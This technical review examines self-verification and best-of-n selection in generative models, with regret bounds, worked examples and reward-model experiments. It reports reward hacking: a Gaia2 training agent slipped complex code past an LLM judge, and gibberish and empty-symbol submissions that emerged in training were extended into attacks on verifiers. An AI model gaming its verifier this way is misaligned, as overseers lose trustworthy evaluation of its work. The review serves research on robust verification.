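# Self-Verification in Generative Models: How Best-of-n and Inference-Time Checking Fail, and Whether Learned Self-Verification Is More Robust

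## How a model checks its own outputs, and what "adversarial" means here

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images, plans or other outputs from a prompt. Most such models produce something different each time they run, so repeated attempts can help. If a model answers a question correctly one time in five, twenty attempts will contain at least one correct answer about 99% of the time. In self-verification, the model itself, or a network that shares its weights, tries to pick out a correct answer. This selection can go wrong in a way that gets worse as the number of attempts grows, and some researchers think that certain kinds of self-verification avoid the problem.

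The generator is the model that produces candidate outputs, and the verifier is whatever scores them. The verifier's score is called the proxy score because it stands in for the true score, which measures actual quality, such as whether a proof is correct or whether the person who asked would find the reply helpful. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write the proxy score as $\hat r(x,y)$ and the true score as $r^*(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They assume that whoever runs the system never observes $r^*$, which is realistic because anyone who had the true score would not need a proxy. Experimenters, however, need to see both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate it, so that they could plot both scores.

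Best-of-n is the simplest way to put a verifier to work:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the generator, all for the same prompt.
2. Compute the proxy score of each.
3. Return the candidate with the highest proxy score.

The procedure never uses the true score. If the proxy ranks candidates exactly as the true score would, a larger n can only help. Otherwise, the last step selects partly for quality and partly for the verifier's mistakes, and the balance between the two changes with n.

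### Four kinds of verifier

The verifier can be a separate reward model, a network that only scores outputs. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early one for grade-school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a generator, drew 100 solutions from it for every training problem, labeled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second network to predict the label. The labels were slightly unreliable, because a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct. Other reward models learn from comparisons, predicting which of two replies a person would prefer.

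Another option, which takes no extra training, is to prompt the generator to judge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studies a form of this in which a language model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out some reasoning, and ends with a verdict such as "Correct". The written critique can also go back to the generator, and repeating this creates a verification-refinement loop. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran such a loop with GPT-4. The model proposes an answer, and a second prompt asks the same model to assess it. The loop stops if the model accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model tries again with a new prompt that contains the critique and the full history of earlier attempts. The loop relies on three abilities that can fail separately: proposing answers, judging them, and explaining what went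 wrong.

A single reasoning model can also learn to solve problems and judge solutions in the same training run, as in one method listed in the survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025). Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that combining the generator and verifier should be possible in principle. They kept the two networks separate because the generator's solutions began to lose diversity after two passes through the training data, and a verifier is not much use when the solutions it chooses from are too similar.

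A model can also check its outputs with an energy function, a network that gives each pair of input and candidate a number, called the energy, which is lower for better matches. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) use one to generate outputs by starting from random noise and repeatedly nudging the candidate in the direction that lowers its energy. They can also do this from several starting points and keep the candidate with the lowest energy, which is best-of-n with the sign of the score reversed.

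The prompted judge, the jointly trained network and the energy function all count as self-verification. A separate reward model doesn't, although the distinction is less sharp than it looks. By default, Cobbe and colleagues started their verifier and generator from the same family of models, at the same size, so the two had a common origin even though they shared no weights afterwards.

### Why checking ought to be easier than producing

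Gladstone and colleagues motivate their design with a maze. To check a path through it, one follows the line from the entrance and sees whether it crosses a wall and whether it ends at the exit. The work grows with the length of the path. Finding a path requires exploring the maze, and most attempts lead to dead ends. Wei names the general idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* and adds more familiar examples, such as Sudoku, where solving takes many trials and checking is trivial. The idea is also called the generation-verification gap, which *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes as an implicit assumption behind much of the work on models that correct themselves.

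In an ordinary maze, the gap between finding a path and checking one is fairly small, because a computer can solve the maze quickly by spreading out from the entrance and marking the cells it has visited. The gap is much larger if the path must visit every junction exactly once and return to its start, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Checking a proposed cycle is about as easy as checking a maze path, but no fast general method for finding one exists unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used this task to show that a language model can learn to tell valid cycles from invalid ones without learning to produce them.

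The asymmetry between generation and verification has limits even in theory. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that generation is provably harder than verification when a question has a single correct answer (again assuming P ≠ NP), but that generation gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows. When many answers are acceptable, it can be easy to produce one but hard to determine exactly which answers qualify, and many open-ended requests are closer to this case.

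The larger difficulty is that a learned verifier may not learn the short, correct checking procedure that complexity theory shows to exist. For graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, Stechly and colleagues wrote a sound verifier (one that never errs) as a single loop over the graph's edges. A network trained on examples of good and bad answers learns whatever happened to separate them. If the only bad maze paths it has seen stop short of the exit, it may well give a high score to a path that reaches the exit through a wall.

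Stechly and colleagues go further. They think a task's complexity should be largely irrelevant to a language model, to the extent that the model is doing something closer to approximate retrieval than to computation. One can accept the narrower point about learned checkers without sharing this view. Some papers overlook that point. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that checking is easier for a language model on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and that language models are aligned with most people. But people's beliefs about P ≠ NP have no bearing on how often a network misses a constraint.

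The evidence on learned checkers is mixed. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suspected that their verifiers often relied on fairly coarse heuristics. In *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024), language models struggled to tell whether a course plan respected its time and capacity limits, a check that a short program can do. But *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three strong models judge the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and compared their judgments with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

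So for strong models the asymmetry probably does hold on average, at least in mathematics. But best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring candidate, so it depends on how the verifier behaves on the few candidates it scores highest, rather than on average.

### Adversarial samples, with and without an adversary

An adversarial sample is a bad output that the verifier scores highly. It can reach the verifier through selection, search or attack, so it isn't always made on purpose.

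When n is large, best-of-n selection can exploit a verifier's errors by chance alone. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand is a bad output that the verifier ranks above every good one. The verifier would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test, because a single draw produces such an output only 0.1% of the time. But the best of 100 is a bad output about 10% of the time ($1-0.999^{100}$), the best of 1,000 about 63%, and the best of 5,000 more than 99%, even though the generator and verifier are unchanged. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

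In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their system's accuracy rose as they drew more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". An ordinary generator produced those solutions while doing grade-school arithmetic.

This pattern, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls, has several names. Gao and colleagues called it overoptimization. Huang and colleagues write "reward overoptimization or reward hacking", treating the terms as synonyms. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, coined "verifier hacking" for what they saw when selecting images. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses both "reward hacking" and "verifier hacking" for the same event within a paragraph. Overoptimization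 is the safer term, because reward hacking can also mean any exploitation of a badly specified objective.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimization as the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. A proxy that only overestimates the true reward doesn't meet this definition. For example, a basketball team chosen by height alone will be less good than its height suggests, but presumably still better than one chosen at random (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). Khalaf and colleagues call the point where further selection starts to do harm the hacking threshold. For best-of-n, it is the number of candidates beyond which the expected true score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

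In search, unlike selection, the score decides where to look next. Ma and colleagues describe a mild version for image generators that work from random noise. The search starts with one sample of noise, tries several close neighbours, keeps the one whose image scores best, and repeats from there. If the verifier is differentiable, the search can instead compute the direction that raises the score fastest and step that way, which is how an energy-based model produces every output. Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles an attack. They compare their model to a generative adversarial network, in which one network is trained to produce outputs that another mistakes for real data, and write that their model optimizes predictions "to try and fool the discriminator".

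Reinforcement learning is also a form of search, spread over a whole training run, because it changes the generator's weights in whatever direction earns more reward. During one such run for *Gaia2*, an agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, and the language model judging them passed them as correct. The developers stopped this by adding a check on style. Ma and colleagues argued that selection did more damage than search in their setting. Drawing candidates from the entire noise space let the verifier's biases dominate quickly, and they turned to small local steps partly as a remedy.

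In an attack, a person or a program outside the system writes a text or alters an image so that the verifier will misjudge it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of hostile inputs that obtain the result the attacker wants, such as a pass for a wrong answer. Attacks and search overlap. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) began with two tricks that emerged during a model's reinforcement learning, submitting empty symbols and submitting gibberish, and extended them into a wider set of attacks for testing many verifiers. Gao and colleagues also considered the possibility that a generator could actively manipulate its own verifier. They thought their models were too weak to do this, but those models were of the GPT-3 generation, and the judgement should not be carried over to current ones.

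The three routes test a verifier on different inputs. Selection tests it only on outputs the generator tends to produce, so the verifier may have large errors on other inputs that never come up. Search moves away from those outputs toward higher scores, and an attacker need not start from them. A verifier could therefore work well when choosing the best of 1,000 candidates and still accept a line of gibberish.

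Most reported failures of best-of-n come from selection or search and involve no attacker. Gladstone and colleagues write that the form of self-verification in their energy-based models "sidesteps the adversarial instabilities reported in prior works", citing Ma and colleagues and Huang and colleagues. Both of those studies examined systems choosing among their own outputs. The claim, if it holds, is therefore about selection and search, and it leaves open how the same models would respond to an input designed to deceive them.

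## What has been proved about best-of-n with an imperfect verifier

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a verifier's proxy scores on the generator's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true score equals the proxy score up to 0.95, but every output scored above that is an adversarial sample with a true score of 0.

The highest of n such scores has probability density $nu^{n-1}$ at the value $u$. Weighting the true score by this density gives the expected true score of whatever best-of-n returns:

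$$\int_0^{0.95} u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du=\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$$

The mean proxy score is simply $n/(n+1)$.

| n | Mean proxy score | Mean true score | Chance of returning an adversarial sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 99% |

The hacking threshold here is four candidates. With 20 candidates, best-of-n does worse than returning the first output it draws, even though the proxy score keeps rising as candidates are added.

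The damage depends on the true scores of the outputs in the top 5%. If those outputs had a true score of 0.9 instead of 0, the verifier would still overrate them, but the mean true score would rise to about 0.904 at 30 candidates and then fall back to 0.900. This meets the definition of over-optimization, but the drop is too small to matter. We therefore need to know how far the true score can fall for verifiers in general, and when it falls at all.

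### How much best-of-n can lose

Huang and colleagues answer the question about depth. They describe the verifier by one number, its mean squared error on the outputs that the generator $\pi$ produces for a given prompt:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

In the worked example $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.048, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.22.

They describe the generator by its coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to good outputs. To measure this, they imagine a better generator $\pi^*$ and compute

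$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ draws evenly from the best 1% of what the real generator produces, $C$ is 100. A large $C$ therefore means poor coverage, and $C$ is infinite if $\pi^*$ relies on outputs that the real generator never produces. The regret is the expected true score of $\pi^*$ minus that of the system under study. For best-of-n, once n is somewhat larger than $C$, they prove that

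$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $R$ is the top of the scoring scale and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor.

The first term is the loss from drawing too few candidates, and it shrinks as n grows because a good output is more likely to be among them. The second is the loss from over-optimization. Best-of-n can return a given output only if one of its n draws produced it, so it returns that output at most n times as often as the generator would. Selection can therefore magnify rare errors, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error to at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. In the earlier case of a verifier fooled by one output in a thousand, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001 if the mistake spans the whole scale from 0 to 1. The second term then reaches 1, the worst possible loss, at n = 1,000.

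This setup allows the proxy score to come from any source. Huang and colleagues note that it can be derived from the generator itself, so their theorems cover self-verification. A generator that scores its own outputs gets the same guarantee as a separate reward model with the same $\varepsilon$. A self-verifier could still do better in practice if its average error is smaller or its errors fall where they do less harm, but that would have to be measured.

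Huang and colleagues also show that no tighter proof could remove the growing term, because for any n above a small constant there is a case in which best-of-n loses about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. For example, a verifier with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can be exact on almost everything but overrate one output in 2,500 by 0.5. With a few thousand candidates, best-of-n will probably sample such an output.

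One term falls with n and the other rises, so the best n balances them, and the regret that remains shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ as the verifier improves. Huang and colleagues show that no method that only samples and scores can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which shrinks like $\varepsilon$. The difference matters for good verifiers. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, and ignoring constants and coverage, the two rates give regrets of 0.01 and 0.001.

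They also prove that best-of-n cannot close this gap in general. For every n, there is a case with good coverage where best-of-n loses at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Someone who knows only the verifier's average error and the generator's coverage therefore cannot pick an n that is always near-optimal. The bad case may differ for each n, so the result doesn't show that every n fails on the same problem.

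However, a well-chosen n brings best-of-n within a logarithmic factor of the optimum if the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ is not large for any output, rather than just small on average. This holds when $\pi^*$ draws evenly from the best 1%, since the ratio is then 100 for each of those outputs. Huang and colleagues expect the largest ratio to be far above the average in most cases, but they grant that plain best-of-n may sometimes be good enough.

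### Inference-time pessimism

In best-of-n, the number of candidates determines both how much computation the system uses and how heavily its choice relies on the verifier. Huang and colleagues' inference-time pessimism algorithm separates the two by adding a second parameter, $\beta$, with larger values reducing the reliance on the verifier.

The algorithm aims at the distribution with the highest expected proxy score after subtracting $\beta$ times its chi-squared divergence from the generator. This divergence is half the average squared amount by which the ratio of new to old probabilities departs from 1. It grows quickly when a few outputs become much more likely than before, which is just what happens in over-optimization. The solution multiplies the generator's probability of each output by

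$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where the cutoff $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Outputs that score below the cutoff disappear, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. A system can draw from this distribution, approximately, without touching the generator's weights:

1. Draw n candidates, score them, and use the scores to estimate $\lambda$.
2. Draw new candidates and go through them in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. This is rejection sampling.
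3. Return the first accepted candidate. If n candidates pass without an acceptance, return one more draw unconditionally.

With $\beta=1/8$ in the worked example, the algorithm rejects every candidate that scores below the cutoff of 0.5, accepts one that scores 0.75 with probability 1/2, and always accepts one that scores 1. The mean true score is 0.65, slightly above best-of-n's peak of 0.62. It stays at 0.65 whether there are a hundred candidates or a million, because the algorithm doesn't search for the highest score in the pool. Extra candidates only make the estimate of $\lambda$ more precise and make it less likely that a pass accepts no candidate.

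The formal guarantee is a regret of at most about

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\varepsilon^2/\beta$$

for every sufficiently large n. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, all three terms are the same size, and the guarantee matches the limit for any method up to a constant. This takes on the order of $R\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon$ candidates. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reach the limit with fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$, so there is little left to save on that side.

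The guarantee doesn't worsen as n grows, but actual performance can start out better than the guarantee and then sink toward it, according to a footnote in the paper. $\beta$ also has to be right. If $\beta$ is 0.00125 in the worked example, the cutoff rises to 0.95, every accepted candidate is an adversarial sample, and the true score is close to 0 no matter how much computation one adds. The best value depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which the operator may not know. Still, tuning $\beta$ is easier than tuning n, because a setting that works with 1,000 candidates won't fall below its guarantee with 10,000.

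*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), co-written by one of the algorithm's inventors, calls the algorithm "overly conservative in practice" because it holds back all unusual outputs equally, including unusually good ones. The paper's alternative penalizes each candidate individually. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical outputs. When its prediction for an output is poor, that output is probably unlike anything the reward model handles reliably. The method subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from the proxy score, then picks the candidate with the highest result as usual.

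Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with linear scores, the advantage of this method over plain best-of-n grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. They acknowledge that their assumptions are somewhat strong. The method also relies on mistakes looking strange, so it would barely penalize a wrong proof written in ordinary prose.

### The shape of the curve

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the proxy scores, but stretching or squeezing the scores changes a verifier's mean squared error even when the ranking stays the same. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this problem by converting each proxy score to a percentile, so that scores are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the worked example. They then ask how the true score can vary as selection gets stronger.

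Unlike the informal definition, their formal definition of the hacking threshold also requires the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to keep rising along with the proxy score beyond the threshold. Here, KL divergence measures how much the probability distribution of the selected outputs differs from that of the generator's usual outputs.

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem is that as n grows, the expected true score either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The score can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking).

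The theorem's title refers to the "inevitability" of reward hacking, and the paper's summary calls the rise and fall in true score "an inevitable property of a broad class of inference-time mechanisms". Both claims are stronger than what the theorem proves. The theorem limits the shapes the true-score curve can take, but steady improvement is one of them, and best-of-n produces it whenever a higher proxy score goes with a higher true score across the whole range. Hacking follows only if the true score falls off among the highest-ranked outputs.

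Even the prediction about shape needs a condition that the theorem leaves out. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true score, but it fails if, for example, the true score is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the proxy score, 1 again for the top 1%, and 0 everywhere else. The mean true score then rises from 0.31 for a single draw to 0.42 for the best of 3, falls to 0.18 for the best of 15, and rises again to 0.63 for the best of 100. The proof uses a result about averages of a fixed function, but the function here changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true score, plotted against the proxy percentile, has at most one turning point. This condition covers the case people mostly have in mind, a verifier that is sound over most of its range and fails at the top.

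To sort prompts or verifiers into the four patterns, Khalaf and colleagues look at whether the true score is rising or falling at the bottom and at the top of the proxy range. These slopes don't settle the worked example, where the true score is flat at 0 across the top 5%. The equation for the best n is more useful. At the peak, the derivative of the expected true score with respect to n is zero, which gives

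$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du=0,$$

with $r^*(u)$ the true score at proxy percentile $u$. In the worked example the solution is n ≈ 3.94, which rounds to the 4 in the table.

Khalaf and colleagues build an algorithm called HedgeTune around this equation. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which the derivative is zero. The difficulty is getting the true scores, for which they suggest a one-time calibration with an expensive judge. This is reasonable if such a judge exists and is much better than the everyday verifier. HedgeTune also assumes a single peak, so in the example with two good regions, it could return n = 3 and miss the much better results at n = 100.

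HedgeTune can also tune two gentler forms of selection. The first, soft best-of-n, draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$. At $\lambda=0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the cutoff in inference-time pessimism.) For a fixed n, the best $\lambda$ makes true and proxy scores uncorrelated among the selected outputs, so increasing $\lambda$ further no longer improves the average true score.

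As n grows with $\lambda$ fixed, the output distribution of soft best-of-n approaches the generator's distribution reweighted by $e^{\lambda\hat r}$, rather than continuing to shift toward the highest score. The proofs in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) use an upper bound of $\log(1+K/n)$ on the KL divergence between these two distributions, where the constant $K$ depends on the prompt and on $\lambda$.

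That limiting distribution maximizes the expected proxy score for a given KL divergence from the generator, which much reinforcement learning from human feedback also aims to do. The other method, Best-of-Poisson, closely approximates this distribution with a single parameter, $\mu$. It sets the number of candidates to one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$, then runs best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, for uniform scores, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible at the same expected proxy score.

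Being nearly optimal for the proxy score doesn't help much if the proxy is wrong about the candidates it scores highest. In the worked example, Best-of-Poisson peaks at a true score of about 0.60 and soft best-of-n with unlimited candidates at about 0.59, both a little below best-of-4. Inference-time pessimism does better in this example because its linear weighting puts less weight on the candidates with the very highest proxy scores.

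### What decides whether more candidates help

A verifier that only accepts or rejects cannot cause the decline in the worked example. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates and counts as failing if there are none. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is correct, $\tau$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance of success is

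$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big),\qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p).$$

The probability of returning a correct answer never falls as $n$ grows. It levels off at the verifier's precision, $\tau p/s$, which is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Here $p$ is the chance that a candidate is correct, $\tau$ and $f$ are the chances that the verifier accepts a correct and an incorrect candidate, and $s$ is the overall acceptance rate. With $p=0.2$, $\tau=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, success is 18% for one candidate, 66% for ten and at most 69% for any number. Ten candidates include a correct one 89% of the time, and the gap between 89% and 66% is mostly due to false acceptances.

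Asking such a verifier several times and taking the majority verdict can lower the ceiling. This matters for self-verification, where the same model is asked repeatedly. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time, accepts a certain fifth of wrong answers 70% of the time, and always rejects the rest. After many votes, it accepts every correct answer and every wrong answer in that fifth. The true acceptance rate rises from 90% to 100%, and the false acceptance rate rises from 14% to 20%. With $p=0.2$ again, precision drops from 62% to 56%. Iyengar proves that, in general, voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies the false acceptance rate by more than the true acceptance rate.

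The decline occurs only if the verifier ranks candidates. Iyengar shows that when the system returns the highest-scoring candidate, its success rate tends, as n grows, to the verifier's precision at the very top of the score range, rather than the verifier's average precision over all the candidates it would accept. For a judge that grades from 1 to 10, this limit is the share of correct answers among those it gives a 10. In the worked example, the outputs at the top are all worthless, so the true score tends to 0.

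Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, describe the same dependence using the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the rate of true acceptances against the rate of false ones as the acceptance threshold varies. The curve determines accuracy at every n. For large n, accuracy depends on the curve's slope in the corner where the verifier accepts almost nothing. An ordinary accuracy test reveals very little about that corner, and Dorner and colleagues prove that results with few candidates generally cannot predict results with many. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines the ROC curve with the generator's coverage to calculate exactly how far a sampling method falls short.

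For problems with definite answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) starts from the fact that best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. With few candidates, the outcome depends mostly on the two groups' average scores, but with many it depends on which group produces more extreme high scores. If both groups' scores are Gaussian, their spreads determine which group does, and the four patterns follow.

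| Group with the higher average score | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy as n grows | Name used by Khalaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises toward 1 | Monotonic improvement |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls toward 0 | Reward hacking |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises toward 1 | Reward grokking |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls toward 0 | Immediate decline |

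The second row is the unpleasant one, because a verifier in that row looks fine in ordinary use. Correct answers score higher on average, so it wins most direct comparisons. In most of the settings that Yano and colleagues examined, correct answers did have the higher average and incorrect ones the wider spread. They estimate the number of candidates at which the incorrect side catches up as

$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

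where $\mu$ is a group's average score, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $c$ and $w$ stand for correct and wrong. This is a rough crossing point, not the exact peak, and it is extremely sensitive. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, $n^\star$ is about 23. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2, it is about 270,000. A verifier can be formally in the hacking regime and never show it at any budget a user would pay for.

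The limits are exactly 0 and 1 because the bell curves have infinite tails. With a coarse scale such as 1 to 10, accuracy will usually converge to a value between 0 and 1, as Iyengar's result implies.

An earlier theorem shows why extreme errors matter so much. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy score as the true score plus an independent error and consider outputs whose proxy score exceeds a very high threshold. If the error has a heavy enough tail, meaning that huge errors are not very rare, a huge proxy score almost always comes from a huge error, and these outputs are on average no better than a random draw. If the error's tail is light enough and the true score has no upper limit, their average true score grows without bound as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. One appeared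 light-tailed on text written by a language model, but its scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The other appeared light-tailed on random strings. Kwa and colleagues warn that real errors are probably not independent of true quality. Independence also limits the damage, because selection then ends up no worse than chance, whereas it ends up far worse in the worked example, where error and quality are closely linked.

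In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) also treat the tail of the score distribution as decisive, but they use "heavy tail" differently. Their scores have a maximum, and a heavy tail means that many candidates score close to it. They model the share of candidates within a distance $d$ of the maximum as $d^{1/\kappa}$. With $\kappa=5$, about 55% of candidates are within 0.05 of the maximum, and with $\kappa=0.5$ only 0.25% are. They argue for pessimism when many candidates are near the maximum and for the more aggressive weighting of soft best-of-n when few are. For each prompt, their algorithm estimates $\kappa$ from the highest scores and chooses a weighting between these two.

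The argument compares upper bounds on regret, and the method with the smaller upper bound does not necessarily have lower regret. Yano and colleagues raise a more basic objection: a heavy tail is harmless if it consists of correct answers. This seems right, and it applies to any rule that uses only proxy scores. If the top 5% in the worked example were the best outputs instead of the worst, the proxy scores would be the same, with $\kappa=1$ in both cases.

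The early-stopping rule from Yano and colleagues has a similar weakness. It doesn't need correct answers for calibration. It fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the curve with the higher average belongs to the correct answers, and stops sampling at the estimated $n^\star$ if the lower-average curve has the wider spread. The assumption fails on any problem where the verifier scores wrong answers higher on average, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which problems those are.

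### What the proofs assume

All the results on best-of-n assume that the generator draws its candidates independently for a given prompt. Search breaks this assumption because each step depends on earlier scores, and so does a verification-refinement loop, because each attempt is based on a critique of the last. If an energy-based model starts from several random points and keeps the result with the lowest energy, the theorems apply to that last step, since the finished candidates are independent of one another. But $\varepsilon$ must then be the verifier's error on outputs already optimized against the same verifier, which could be much larger than its error on ordinary samples.

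The lower bounds of Huang and colleagues are also worst-case results. For a given verifier error, there is some pair of generator and verifier on which best-of-n does badly, but the bounds don't establish how common such pairs are. They don't imply that any particular model will get worse as n grows, and a self-verifying model that kept improving up to n = 1,000 would not contradict them.

None of the theorems accounts for an attacker. Their guarantees rely on the fact that best-of-n returns an output at most n times as often as the generator produces it. If the generator writes some line of gibberish once in $10^{30}$ attempts, the verifier's score for that line has almost no effect on the result, even with a million candidates, and the line adds almost nothing to $\varepsilon$. But an attacker can submit that line to the verifier directly. An attacker who controls only the prompt can also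 do harm, because $\varepsilon$ is defined separately for each prompt, and a verifier with a small error on most prompts may have a very large one on the prompt the attacker picks.

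## Best-of-n experiments with language models

The experiments below build on a 2022 design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A large "gold" reward model trains a smaller proxy, the proxy selects one of n responses, and the gold model scores the selected response. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score rose and then fell as n increased.

For questions with definite answers, an answer key can replace the gold model, but it checks only the final answer, so it counts a lucky guess as correct. A gold model also makes mistakes, and a proxy trained on its preferences can inherit them. When both models overrate a response, it counts as a success, so experiments with a gold model probably miss some of the over-optimization that a careful human would notice.

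Drawing thousands of new responses for every value of n would take a lot of compute, so most of the experiments below simulate best-of-n by sampling repeatedly from one large pool of responses per prompt. This is sensible, but at the largest n, the result for a single prompt depends mostly on whether one or two responses happened to be right. For example, a sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 contains the pool's highest-scoring response more than half the time. Averages over many prompts can still be precise.

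### Four reward models on the same problems

Huang and colleagues tested four reward models as verifiers, ranging in size from OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project, to ArmoRM, which builds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The generators were open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The main task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. A response had a true score of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 responses per problem from each generator.

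With OASST as the verifier, accuracy on GSM8K rose over the first candidates and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. By 8,192 candidates, all four generators in the table below were less accurate than with a single response. With ArmoRM, the same generators became much more accurate. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response for best-of-n and for inference-time pessimism, the algorithm that limits how much selection relies on the verifier.

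| Generator | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

The pattern was similar on 512 harder problems from the MATH benchmark and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Counting GSM8K, there were eleven combinations of generator and task. With OASST, best-of-n ended below a single response in nine of them. The largest loss was 20%, for Mistral-7B on MATH. The three losses on MMLU were no larger than about one standard error, so they may be noise. With each of the other three reward models, best-of-n ended above a single response in all eleven combinations. Two of these models more than doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy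 on MATH.

These figures describe only the endpoint, so some of the 33 curves may have peaked earlier and then partly declined. But Huang and colleagues also found curves that never declined. For one GSM8K problem, they plotted ArmoRM's scores for every response from Gemma-2-2B. The highest score for a wrong answer was below the highest score for a right one, so best-of-n with a large enough n would always return a right answer. They also tried 128 open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to separate the two methods.

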